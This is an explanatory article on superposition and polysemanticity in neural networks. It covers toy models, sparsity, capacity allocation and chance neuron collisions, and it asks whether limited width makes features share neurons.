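# Do resource limits make neural networks represent information efficiently?

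## What would it mean for a network to use its capacity efficiently?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable settings. Training gradually changes these settings until the function does something useful, such as predicting the next word of a text. Engineers normally choose the network's size before training and keep it fixed throughout. Many researchers think this fixed size shapes what the network learns, and that a network with too little room packs many pieces of information into the same few components, and so represents them efficiently. This matters in practice because packed information is hard for people to interpret, and much current work on understanding AI systems assumes that networks pack information this way. Whether the idea is right depends on what "room" and "efficiently" mean, and each word has several meanings.

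### Neurons, weights and features

Take a language model, a network that predicts text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a new list from the old one. Much of this work falls to neurons. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and puts the total through a simple function. One common function, the ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones alone. In symbols, neuron $i$ turns the incoming list $x$ into

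$$a_i = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i).$$

The result $a_i$ is the neuron's activation, which varies with the input. The weights $w_i$ and the bias $b_i$ are parameters, which change only during training. A layer's width, $m$, is the number of neurons in it, and a network's parameter budget is the number of adjustable weights it has. In transformers, the design behind today's language models, layers of neurons alternate with attention layers, which move information between tokens.

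At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. This is about 0.69 for a probability of one half and about 2.3 for one tenth. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over a huge body of text. Nothing in this procedure explicitly tells the model to learn French or grammar, or to be efficient.

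Knowing that a text is in French helps a language model predict what comes next. For example, the word "pain" is likely to be followed by different words in a French recipe than in an English medical note. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched a family of language models for neurons that track properties of the text, such as its language, and found individual neurons that were active almost only on French text. When they set one of these neurons to zero in a model with 70 million parameters, the loss rose by about 8% on French text and barely changed on other text. "This text is in French" is a feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents.

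Researchers do not agree on a stricter definition of a feature. Gurnee and colleagues require a property that most people would recognise. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also allow concepts that people have no words for. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) had in mind a property to which a sufficiently large network would devote a neuron. The number of features in a network depends on the definition. French might count as one feature, or French nouns and French verbs might count as two, so any claim that a network has more features than neurons is also uncertain.

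### Sharing neurons and sharing directions

The activations of $m$ neurons, taken together, mark a point in a space with $m$ dimensions. A feature can have a neuron to itself, but it can also correspond to a direction in this space, which is a fixed pattern of activity across several neurons. If $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ on some input and $w_i$ now stands for its direction, the layer's activations are the sum

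$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_n w_n,$$

where $n$ is the number of features. This picture is itself a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues list evidence that many features fit it and that some do not.

A space with $m$ dimensions can hold at most $m$ directions at right angles to one another. If a network represents $n$ features and $n$ is no larger than $m$, each feature can have its own such direction, and a later layer can recover its strength without error. If $n$ is larger than $m$, some features must have overlapping directions. This is called superposition, and it causes interference between features. Suppose the directions for "French" and "computer code" overlap by 0.2, on a scale where identical directions score 1. A page that activates the code feature at full strength then also registers as 0.2 French, although it contains no French.

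A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is polysemantic, and one that responds to a single feature is monosemantic. Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to "prime factors", "International Coven", and much else. They also found three polysemantic neurons whose summed activity picks out the phrase "social security" almost perfectly, though none does so alone. Superposition leads to polysemantic neurons because, when a layer represents far more features than it has neurons, the average neuron must respond to more than one.

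A neuron can respond to several features without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, gives the example of two features on two neurons, with the feature directions rotated by 45 degrees. If the features are French and formal style, French might raise both neurons, while formal style raises one and lowers the other. Each neuron responds to both features, but the features don't interfere because their directions are still at right angles. The sum of the two activations gives back French, up to a fixed scale, and their difference gives back formality. A neuron can also seem to mix meanings because it responds to a word that has more than one. For example, a neuron active on river banks and on savings banks may be tracking the word "bank", a confound that *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) identifies in existing measures.

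### Three kinds of sparsity

"Sparse" means mostly zero, or mostly absent, and three different things in this subject can be sparse.

A feature is sparse when the probability $p$ that it is present in an input is small. Feature sparsity is a property of the data. For example, a minority of texts are in French, and far fewer mention a particular village in Normandy.

Activation sparsity is the share of neurons that are inactive on a given input. *BitSparse* (2026) measured it in a language model with 8 billion parameters and found that about 93% of activations in the neuron layers were zero. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, raised the share above 99% in their own models by adding a mild penalty on activations during training. The models in both papers use versions of the ReLU, which produces exact zeros. Many current models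 use smoother functions that rarely do, so a neuron in these models has to count as inactive when its activation is small enough to ignore. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues point out in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) that methods built on exact zeros do not carry over directly to such models.

In a weight-sparse network, most of the weights are exactly zero, so most possible connections are missing whatever the input. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models in which only about one weight in a thousand is non-zero, while one activation in four may be non-zero. A mixture of experts groups neurons into blocks and runs only a few blocks on each token. Most of its weights are unused on any given token, but nearly all of them are non-zero, so Gao and colleagues count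 it as dense in weights.

### What can run short

A network can be short of at least six things.

| Resource | What one counts | One way to save it | What that may leave as it was, or raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | neurons or dimensions in a layer | let features overlap | weights needed to separate the features again |
| Parameters | adjustable, non-zero weights | reuse one layer's weights in several layers | arithmetic |
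| Bits per weight | precision of each stored weight | quantization (storing weights with fewer bits) | number of weights |
| Arithmetic per input | multiplications and additions | mixture of experts | parameters |
| Energy | electricity, or a brain's metabolic fuel | fewer active neurons | width |
| Training time | hours on given hardware | stop earlier | cost of each later use |

A made-up example shows how much these can differ. Suppose 10,000 features matter and each is present in one input in a thousand, independently of the others, so about ten are present at once. In one layer, each feature has its own neuron, so the layer has 10,000 neurons, of which about ten are active on a typical input. A second layer has only 1,000 neurons and represents each feature with a random set of twenty. If every neuron has the same number of incoming weights, the second layer has a tenth as many of these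 weights and needs a tenth of the arithmetic on hardware that computes every neuron. But each of its neurons is shared by about 200 features, and about 180 neurons are active on a typical input instead of ten.

The features can still be read, because the chance that all twenty neurons of an absent feature are active is negligible. But Shi and colleagues note that a full readout, which separates the features again, needs a weight for every pair of dimension and feature, or 10 million weights here.

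Which of the two layers is more efficient depends on which resource is limited. If it is width, the shared code is far more efficient. If it is the number of active neurons, as it largely is for a brain, the dedicated code uses about one-eighteenth as many. Elhage and colleagues argue that artificial networks are fundamentally constrained by arithmetic rather than by the number of neurons, although the two go together in most designs. If a computer did arithmetic only for active neurons, an engineer could remove the interference by splitting each polysemantic neuron into dedicated ones, with about the same amount of arithmetic. Elhage and colleagues think this idealized case is probably too optimistic for real hardware.

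Measures of efficiency also conflict in working systems. In *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021), Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues compared a standard transformer with one that reuses the same weights at every layer. Reuse reduces the number of parameters, but not the amount of arithmetic or the memory needed to store activations during training. *The Framework Tax* (2023) adds that counts of arithmetic often fail to predict actual running speed, and *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022) adds that a longer input increases the arithmetic without adding parameters.

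A sparse network does not necessarily run efficiently. The weight-sparse models of Gao and colleagues have very few connections, yet they need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors work best on dense blocks of numbers, so Cetin and colleagues had to write special software before layers with mostly zero activations ran any faster. Even with over 99% of activations at zero, the gain in running speed was at most about 20%.

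"Capacity", meaning how much a network can hold, also needs a careful definition. Shi and colleagues distinguish seven quantities with that name, but three units are enough here: features, dimensions and bits. Capacity in features is the number of features that a later layer can recover to a stated accuracy. For capacity in dimensions, *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) assigns each feature the fraction of a dimension it occupies, and these fractions add up to no more than the width. Capacity in bits depends on precision, so width limits it only when precision is also limited. A million 16-bit weights can store at most 16 million bits, whereas a single activation with unlimited decimal places could in principle store any amount of information.

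We can say that a network uses a resource efficiently for a given task if no other arrangement with the same amount of that resource would reach a lower loss. For width, Shi and colleagues propose a partial test that compares the error of a shared code with that of the best code of the same width whose directions do not overlap.

### The argument and three claims inside it

The common argument that limits produce efficient codes has four steps.

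1. The training data contain more useful features than the network has room for.
2. Training moves the weights towards a lower loss.
3. Fitting an extra feature into shared room gives a lower loss than leaving it out.
4. So training arrives at codes in which features share room.

The opening premise is plausible for language. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token sequences, and many of them, like "social security", have a meaning beyond that of their separate tokens. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models can recall facts about people who are only modestly well known, whose names presumably appear less than once in a million tokens.

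Sharing capacity makes sense when features are sparse, meaning that each is present in few inputs. Take two independent features, each present in one input in a hundred. Leaving one out causes an error whenever it occurs, once in a hundred inputs. Sharing causes serious errors mainly when both occur together, once in ten thousand inputs, provided the network can filter out the weak false signals that each causes when it occurs alone. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, which may not lead to a better code even when one exists. Elhage and colleagues built their toy model, a very small network trained on artificial data, to test whether training finds such codes.

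Evidence can bear on three separate claims here, and they can fail separately.

The sufficiency claim is that a shortage of dimensions is enough to make features share them. The claim would be false if networks with fewer dimensions than useful features dropped the surplus features and represented the rest separately, even where sharing would have lowered the loss. It would need narrowing if sharing appeared only when features are sparse, or only with certain activation functions. The cleanest tests use artificial data, where the experimenter decides how many features there are.

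The necessity claim is that features share capacity only when it is scarce. Superposition cannot test this claim, because by definition it involves more features than dimensions. The claim is about overlapping directions and polysemantic neurons, and a network that develops them despite having width to spare would be evidence against it. If such networks are common, a polysemantic neuron in a language model is weak evidence that the model lacks capacity.

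The claim that real networks are short of capacity is the hardest to test, because nobody has a list of the features in a large language model, and Barez and colleagues still class superposition in such models as a hypothesis. Several findings would count against a shortage: fewer features than dimensions, wider layers that don't lower loss, neurons that can be deleted without harm, or weights that store far fewer bits than they could. Each finding bears on only one resource, so a model may be short of width but still have bits to spare in its weights. A network may also have unused capacity only because its training stopped early.

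## Why would a shortage of dimensions make features share them?

The toy model of Elhage and colleagues directly tests whether a shortage of dimensions is enough to make features share them. The network has fewer dimensions than features, and after training its weights show which features it kept, which it dropped and which overlap.

### How the toy model works

An input is a list of $n$ numbers, $f_1$ to $f_n$, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability $1-p$, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If feature 3 stands for French text, then $f_3 = 0$ means the text contains no French. In the basic version, the features occur independently.

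A narrow linear layer compresses these $n$ numbers into the $m$ numbers of $h$, the sum of the feature directions $w_i$, each multiplied by its strength $f_i$. The network then has to estimate all $n$ strengths from $h$ alone. For feature $i$, it measures how far $h$ points along $w_i$, adds a bias and applies a ReLU:

$$\hat f_i = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot h + b_i) = \text{ReLU}\Big(|w_i|^2 f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j + b_i\Big).$$

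The term with $f_i$ is the signal, and the sum over the other features is the interference. If the network has dropped a feature, a positive bias lets it output the feature's average strength as a best guess. If the feature shares dimensions with others, a negative bias removes weak false signals. For example, a bias of −0.2 cancels a false signal of 0.2. It also subtracts 0.2 from the true signal, but a slightly longer $w_i$ can make up for that.

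Training lowers the average of

$$L = \sum_i I_i\,(f_i - \hat f_i)^2,$$

where the importance $I_i$ says how much an error on feature $i$ counts. In a real network, importance would correspond to how much a feature helps with predictions.

Elhage and colleagues trained such a network with five features of unequal importance and two dimensions. When every feature was always present, the network represented the two most important features in directions at right angles and dropped the other three. At $p = 0.2$ it represented four features, as two pairs with opposite directions. At $p = 0.1$ it represented all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. The shortage of dimensions was the same in all three cases, and only the sparsity of the features changed.

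### Why a linear readout gains nothing

Without the ReLU, sharing never pays in this model. Elhage and colleagues explain this with a formula adapted from earlier work on linear networks, in which the loss behaves like

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1-|w_i|^2)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(w_i \cdot w_j)^2.$$

Representing more features lowers the left-hand sum, but any overlap between their directions, positive or negative, raises the right-hand sum. Once the dimensions are full, adding another overlapping feature raises the right-hand sum at least as much as it lowers the left-hand one.

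Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, give a short proof for equally important features whose strengths average zero. Put all the products $w_i \cdot w_j$ into an $n \times n$ table $A$. Compared with a network that always outputs zero, a linear network lowers the loss by an amount proportional to

$$\sum_i (2\lambda_i - \lambda_i^2),$$

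where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $A$, the factors by which it stretches certain special directions. Each term is at most 1, which it reaches at $\lambda_i = 1$. Because the $w_i$ have only $m$ dimensions, at most $m$ eigenvalues differ from zero. So a linear network can save at most $m$ features' worth of loss, however it arranges the directions. An overlapping code can equal a code without overlaps, but it can't beat it.

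A nonlinear readout changes this because it can treat weak and strong signals differently. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner analyse readouts that raise their totals to an odd power. Cubing, for example, shrinks a false signal of 0.1 to 0.001 but leaves a true signal of 1 unchanged. With a cubic readout and more than $m^3$ very sparse features, the best possible saving grows like $p\,m^3$, compared with $p\,m$ for codes without overlap. For dense features with well-behaved distributions of strength, any code saves at most a constant multiple of $m$, and codes without overlap already achieve a saving of that order. The advantage of overlap therefore depends on sparsity but doesn't require a ReLU.

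### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case shows where the advantage comes from. Take two equally important features and one dimension, so that $h$ is a single number.

The network can give the dimension to one feature and drop the other. It then reads the kept feature perfectly and always outputs the dropped feature's mean, which is $p/2$. The expected error is the variance of the dropped feature. Its average square is $p/3$, so the variance is

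$$\frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4}.$$

Alternatively, the network can store the features in opposite directions, with $w_1 = 1$, $w_2 = -1$ and no biases. Then $h = f_1 - f_2$, and the estimates are $\text{ReLU}(f_1 - f_2)$ and $\text{ReLU}(f_2 - f_1)$. If only feature 1 is present, $h$ is positive, the first estimate is exactly right, and the ReLU turns the negative total for feature 2 into the correct answer, zero. The same holds the other way round. Errors arise only when both features are present, which happens with probability $p^2$. Each estimate is then wrong by the smaller of the two strengths. The square of the smaller of two such random numbers averages 1/6, so the two errors together cost

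$$p^2 \left(\frac{1}{6} + \frac{1}{6}\right) = \frac{p^2}{3}.$$

| Probability $p$ that a feature is present | Cost of dropping one feature | Cost of storing both in opposite directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |
| 0.1 | 0.0308 | 0.0033 |
| 4/7 (about 0.57) | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 0.8 | 0.107 | 0.213 |

Sharing a dimension gives a lower loss than dropping a feature whenever $p$ is below 4/7. At $p = 0.1$, dropping a feature gives about nine times the loss of sharing, while at $p = 0.8$ it gives half. For rare features, the loss from dropping is proportional to $p$ and the loss from sharing is proportional to $p^2$, so the ratio between them grows as features become rarer.

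The threshold of 4/7 holds only for these fixed weights. Suppose the network instead stores both features at reduced strength, so that its estimates before the ReLU are $(f_1 - f_2)/2 + p/2$ and $(f_2 - f_1)/2 + p/2$. A linear readout with these weights gives exactly the same error as dropping one feature, as expected from the proof above. The ReLU replaces any negative estimate with zero, which brings it closer to the true strength, since true strengths are never negative. A shared code with adjustable weights therefore beats dropping a feature at every $p$ below 1. But the benefit of this code is tiny when features are common, about 0.3% for $p = 0.8$.

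Sharing is harder to justify when the features differ in importance. If one feature matters a tenth as much as the other, the same calculation with the original fixed weights gives a threshold of $p = 0.16$ instead of 4/7. Dropping the minor feature adds little to the loss, whereas sharing also makes the estimate of the major one less accurate.

Sparsity matters because an overlapping code cannot represent every combination of features. In the example above, two features present at full strength give $h = 0$, the same as an empty input. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same problem with colours. If red, green and blue are placed at equal angles in a plane, a dark red with one-third red and nothing else lands on the same point as a salmon with full red, two-thirds green and two-thirds blue. If at most two of the three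 colours may be present at once, the salmon is ruled out and each point in the plane corresponds to only one mixture.

### The measured phase diagram

Elhage and colleagues trained networks on this two-feature problem to see whether training finds the better code. They varied the importance of the second feature from a tenth to ten times that of the first, and the probability $p$ from 1 down to 0.01. At each setting they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the other nine.

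Elhage and colleagues found three outcomes. When features were dense, the whole dimension went to either the first feature or the second, whichever was more important, and the other got no direction. When features were sparse enough, the two had opposite directions. The boundaries between these outcomes were sharp and resembled those calculated by comparing the losses of the three arrangements. They call this a phase change because the best arrangement changes abruptly as sparsity and relative importance vary smoothly. A network with three features and two dimensions showed similar jumps.

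With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the average number of dimensions per represented feature fell unevenly as features became rarer. It stayed near 1, then near 1/2 over a wide range of sparsity. At 1/2, each feature was paired with another pointing in the opposite direction. Individual features also clustered at other fractions, such as 2/3 for three directions in a triangle and 2/5 for five in a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues suspect that these neat shapes are partly a peculiarity of the toy model.

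Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated the experiment with 20 dimensions, equally important features and three training runs per setting. With 40 features, none shared a dimension when all were always present. About 74% shared at $p = 0.7$, and all of them did at $p = 0.2$. With 80 or 160 features, sharing set in later. There was none at $p = 0.7$, roughly half the features shared at $p = 0.4$, and all shared at $p = 0.2$. (Bal's measure also counts a dropped feature as unshared, so "none shared" does not mean that the network kept every feature.)

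Bal also ran a control with 20 features in 20 dimensions, so there was no shortage. After enough training, no features shared a dimension at any level of sparsity. When each feature was present in one input in a hundred, about 82% of the features seemed to share dimensions after 1,500 training steps, but this apparent sharing disappeared after 8,000. Rare features appear in few training examples, so the network learns them slowly, and a partly trained network can look as if it has too few dimensions.

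### Dividing up a dimension

Opposite pairs give each feature half a dimension. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* turns this into a general account of how a network divides its width. The capacity of feature $i$, counted in dimensions, is

$$C_i = \frac{|w_i|^4}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2},$$

where the sum includes feature $i$ itself. A feature whose direction is at right angles to all others has $C_i = 1$. In an opposite pair of equal length each feature has $C_i = 1/(1+1) = 1/2$, and a dropped feature has zero. Since the capacities add up to at most $m$, they behave like shares of a fixed budget.

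When a network has limited capacity to divide among its features, moving some from one feature to another reduces the loss if the second feature would benefit more from it. At the best allocation, a little extra capacity must therefore reduce the loss equally for every feature that has only a fraction of a dimension. A feature gets a full dimension if the last bit of capacity needed to complete it still reduces the loss by more than this common rate. It gets none if even the first bit would reduce the loss by less.

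Under this rule, features get fractional shares only if each increase in capacity helps a feature less than the one before (diminishing returns). With increasing returns, giving two features half a dimension each is worse than giving one of them a whole dimension, so each feature gets either a whole dimension or none.

The paper works this out exactly for a network that has to compute something. The target is a weighted sum of squares, $v_1 f_1^2 + v_2 f_2^2 + \dots$, where $v_i$ is the importance of feature $i$, and each of the $m$ neurons squares its input. The features have mean zero and variance 1. The expected loss is

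$$(k-1)\sum_i (|w_i|^2 - v_i)^2 + 2\sum_{i \neq j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2,$$

where $k$ is the kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails of a distribution are. A Gaussian (the bell curve) has $k = 3$. A feature that is usually zero and occasionally large has a much higher value. As $k$ rises, errors on the features themselves weigh more, relative to the false relationships that overlapping directions create.

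In this model, features get fractional shares of a dimension only if the kurtosis $k$ is above 3, meaning the inputs have heavier tails than a Gaussian. If $k$ is 3 or less, the $m$ most important features can each take a whole dimension and the rest get nothing. A feature that is present with probability $p$, and uniform on a range centred on zero when present, has $k = 9/(5p)$, so sharing requires $p$ below 0.6. At $p = 0.1$, $k$ is 18, and features get a fractional share if their importance is between about 12% and 100% of the level needed for a full dimension.

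The figure of 0.6 is close to the 4/7 of the two-feature sum, but this may be a coincidence because the tasks and readouts differ. Capacities in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues tend to stick at 1/2, whereas in the quadratic model they vary smoothly between 0 and 1, and the shared features all belong to one large overlapping group. A neuron in the quadratic model therefore tends to mix many features instead of two. The network's design affects how features share dimensions, even when the shortage is the same.

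### Larger networks

In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) checked whether trained toy models use all their dimensions. They trained 3,200 networks with 1,024 equally important features, varying the width from 16 to 512 and the share of inputs lacking a given feature from 0 to 99%. The features' capacities added up to approximately the full width throughout, with slightly more left over when features were very sparse. This shows that training wastes almost no dimensions, but it doesn't by itself show that features share them, because a network that gives each dimension to one feature and drops the rest also uses every dimension.

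Whether a network keeps every feature depends on how many are present at once. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained toy models with 10,000 equally frequent features, of which 50 were present in an average input. In narrow networks, some features had directions of appreciable length and the rest had directions of almost zero length, although nothing in the data distinguished the two groups. Guo and colleagues call this partial representation. As they increased the width, the represented group grew until it included every feature, which they call full representation. Even the narrow networks represented more features than they had dimensions, so they made some features share dimensions and dropped the rest.

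The two phases reflect the same choice as in the two-feature case. The cost of dropping a feature doesn't depend on the width. The cost of representing it comes from interference, which grows with the number of features present and shrinks as the network gets wider. If $E$ is the average number of features present, the two costs become comparable at a width of roughly

$$m^* \sim E \log \frac{n}{E},$$

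which is a few hundred dimensions in this experiment, up to a constant factor. (How this compares with the general limits on how many features fit is a matter for capacity theory.) Below this width, dropped features account for most of the loss, and extra width lowers it slowly. Above it, the loss falls approximately in proportion to $1/m$. When some features are more frequent than others, the frequent ones get directions first and occupy more room.

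Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024), in *The Persian Rug*, explain why the ReLU matters so much in large networks. When $p$ is small, nearly all features are absent from any one input, so most of the possible error comes from false signals on absent features. A negative bias and a ReLU can remove most of these at once. In one trained network, with each feature present in 4.5% of inputs, the biases were all close to −0.18, and the network multiplied each feature's own signal by about 1.29 to compensate. With a linear readout, the loss fell only in proportion to the added width, but with a ReLU and very sparse features, it dropped almost to zero while the width was still far below the number of features.

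Cowsik and colleagues also used a formula to construct weights that make the interference as small as possible, and these weights reached the same loss as the trained networks. This supports the last step of the common argument, that training arrives at good shared codes. Training is less reliable in very small networks. Elhage and colleagues report that it often gets stuck in a worse arrangement when there are only two dimensions, so they had to train each network several times and keep the best.

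### How far the result depends on the set-up

In these models, a shortage of dimensions makes it useful for independent features to share them only if the features are also sparse and the readout is nonlinear. If either condition fails, the network does at least as well by representing only as many features as it has dimensions. Language models plausibly meet both conditions, since most features are absent from most texts and the models contain nonlinear functions throughout. But Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of their findings carry over to real networks.

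The result also depends on what the loss penalises. The toy model's loss penalises every false signal on an absent feature. *alternative models of superposition*, a LessWrong forum post that its authors describe as about 30 hours' work, changes the loss to count errors only on features that are present. Dozens of features then fit into two dimensions, compared with five in the original set-up. A language model's loss depends on its predictions, so a false signal matters only as far as it changes them. The toy model may therefore overstate the harm from interference in some cases and understate it in others.

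The assumption that features occur independently is harder to defend for language, where words such as "December" and "Christmas" tend to appear in the same texts. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained versions of the toy model to store which of 10,000 common words appear in passages from Wikipedia. They found that overlap between the representations of related words can help. The presence of "December" is evidence for "Christmas", so the false signal created by the overlap is in the right direction more often than not. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, encourages this kind of overlap.

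When features are correlated, even a linear readout can benefit from overlap. If two features always have the same strength, one direction stores both without error. In a smaller experiment, Prieto and colleagues used twelve features whose correlations followed a circle, like those between the months of the year. Networks with a ReLU and fewer than six dimensions arranged the features in a circle, much as a linear network would. With six to ten dimensions, the features formed opposite pairs, and with twelve, each feature had its own dimension. The circular code is an exception to the rule that sharing needs a nonlinearity, though one could also say the data contained fewer than twelve independent features.

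## Do neurons take on several meanings even when there is room to spare?

Toy networks make features share dimensions when there are too few dimensions and the features are sparse. But neurons can also come to respond to unrelated features through accidents of training, or because the network stores its features in directions that don't line up with its neurons. A polysemantic neuron in a language model is therefore not, on its own, good evidence that the model has too few dimensions.

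### Collisions by chance

*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) describes how neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough of them for every feature to have its own. The paper calls this incidental polysemanticity. Because a network starts with random weights, one neuron happens to respond slightly more strongly than the others to a given feature. Training can amplify this difference until that neuron alone represents the feature. If the same neuron starts with the strongest response to two features, such as dogs and aeroplanes, it may end up representing both.

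A preliminary report of this work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, analyses a small example. The network resembles the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, but it has at least as many hidden neurons as features ($m \geq n$) and no biases. Each training input contains exactly one feature, at strength 1. Training also penalises the sum of the absolute activations, which favours codes with few active neurons. If $w_{ik}$ is the weight between feature $i$ and neuron $k$, the loss is

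$$L = \sum_i \Big[(1-|w_i|^2)^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot w_j)^2 + \lambda \sum_k |w_{ik}|\Big].$$

The first term pushes each feature's direction towards length 1, and the middle term penalises directions that point the same way. The last term penalises activations, with strength $\lambda$.

If we ignore interference and constant factors, training changes the size of each non-zero weight at the rate

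$$(1-|w_i|^2)\,|w_{ik}| - \lambda.$$

Large weights grow faster than small ones, but the penalty shrinks them all at the same rate. Weights above $\lambda/(1-|w_i|^2)$ therefore grow and the rest shrink. As the direction's length $|w_i|$ approaches 1, this threshold rises and more weights fall below it and shrink to zero, until only one neuron represents the feature.

Each of the $m$ neurons is equally likely to start with the largest weight for a given feature, so two features share the same largest-weight neuron with probability $1/m$. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs among $n$ features, so the expected number of pairs that share a neuron in this way is about $n^2/2m$.

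The outcome of a collision depends on the signs of the two weights. If they are the same, each feature also activates the other's output, and training shrinks one or both weights until the collision ends. If they are opposite, the product $w_i \cdot w_j$ is negative and the output ReLU removes the false signal. The two features can then share the neuron without increasing the loss, so training does not separate them. About half of all collisions involve opposite signs, which gives roughly $n^2/4m$ polysemantic neurons.

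The researchers trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, and the number of polysemantic neurons followed this formula fairly closely. The formula gives 64 polysemantic neurons at the smallest width and 4 at the largest, where there are 16 neurons for every feature. Polysemantic neurons become rare only when the number of neurons approaches the square of the number of features, about 65,000 here.

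These networks are a counterexample to the necessity claim. The colliding features have opposite directions in a single dimension, while other dimensions stand empty.

### How far chance collisions depend on the set-up

In this example, two features never occur together, so sharing a neuron does no harm. A reader of *Incidental polysemanticity* predicted in a comment that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features sometimes occurred together and training lasted long enough. The researchers agreed that the assumption matters, but replied that most pairs of unrelated features occur together very rarely.

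In Bal's control experiment, which had 20 independent features in 20 dimensions, all sharing disappeared after enough training, as the reader would predict. But Bal's toy model has no penalty on activations, and such a penalty can keep two features on the same neuron. To separate them, training has to move at least one to an empty neuron, starting with a tiny weight $\varepsilon$. The penalty grows in proportion to $\varepsilon$, whereas the accuracy of the estimates improves only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. When $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the added penalty outweighs the gain in accuracy, so training pushes the weight back to zero, even if complete separation would lower the loss.

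The researchers say that this kind of penalty is not very common in practice. Lecomte and colleagues report that noise in the neurons can also produce incidental polysemanticity. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024), a review of research on how networks work internally, describes a related effect of dropout, a training method that switches off neurons at random. Dropout makes a network more likely to store each feature on several neurons as a safeguard, and a neuron may then carry parts of several features.

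### Features at right angles that miss the neurons

Rotation, as in the earlier example of French and formal style, makes neurons polysemantic without any overlap between features. Suppose that these two features have the directions $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(-0.6, 0.8)$, which are at right angles. A text that is French at strength 1 and formal at strength 0.5 then produces the activations

$$h = 1 \cdot (0.8, 0.6) + 0.5 \cdot (-0.6, 0.8) = (0.5, 1.0).$$

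Measuring $h$ along the two directions gives back exactly $0.4 + 0.6 = 1$ and $-0.3 + 0.8 = 0.5$. Rotating the axes by about 37 degrees would give each feature its own neuron.

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) treats polysemanticity as a consequence of this freedom to choose axes. Its examples include a neuron near the output of the image classifier ResNet50 that responds to both lipstick and wild boars.

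Rotation is a less convincing explanation when a ReLU acts on each neuron separately. In the example above, a text that is fully formal but not French gives $(-0.6, 0.8)$, which a ReLU turns into $(0, 0.8)$. The readings are then 0.48 for French and 0.64 for formality, instead of 0 and 1. Such a layer has what researchers call a privileged basis, because the ReLU makes the neurons' axes different from other directions.

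More generally, suppose that activations are never negative, that they are zero when no feature is present, and that each feature can occur alone. Then no feature's direction can contain a negative number. Two features at right angles have a dot product of zero, and because every term in that sum is zero or positive, they can't share a neuron. Rotation remains possible if neurons are partly active at rest, so that a feature can lower their activity as well as raise it. The ResNet50 neurons also come after a ReLU, so rotation could explain the lipstick and wild boars only if some condition like this holds. Rotation is much easier in the lists of numbers that pass between a transformer's layers, where no function like the ReLU singles out the axes.

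Some computations also benefit from mixing features. The forum post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of multiplying two independent numbers, using the identity

$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2}{4}.$$

In the post, a four-neuron network trained on this task learned an approximation of this kind. Its neurons respond to both $x$ and $y$, although there are twice as many neurons as inputs. One could also say that the true features are $x+y$ and $x-y$, in which case the neurons are less mixed than they seem.

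### Why a list of inputs cannot identify the cause

Researchers often interpret a neuron by collecting the inputs that activate it most. This method doesn't show why a neuron responds to several features, and it can even hide that the neuron does so. In the harmless collisions described above, one feature raises the neuron's activation and the other lowers it, so only the first shows up in the collected inputs.

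People can also see meanings in lists that aren't there. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, collected the ten sentences that most strongly activated each of 25 neurons in BERT, a language model. They did the same for 33 random directions and drew 29 sets of ten random sentences. Two people looked for a pattern shared by the sentences in each set, without knowing whether the set was random. Both found a pattern for 80% of the neurons, 82% of the random directions and 14% of the random sets.

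The patterns also depended on where the sentences came from. For one neuron, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, while those from Wikipedia described dated events. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest out in any direction tend to resemble one another. A list of similar sentences is therefore weak evidence that the network uses a direction, and two unrelated lists are weak evidence that a neuron stores two features. Their "neurons" were the coordinates of BERT's final output, which don't pass through a ReLU, so neurons elsewhere might differ more from random directions.

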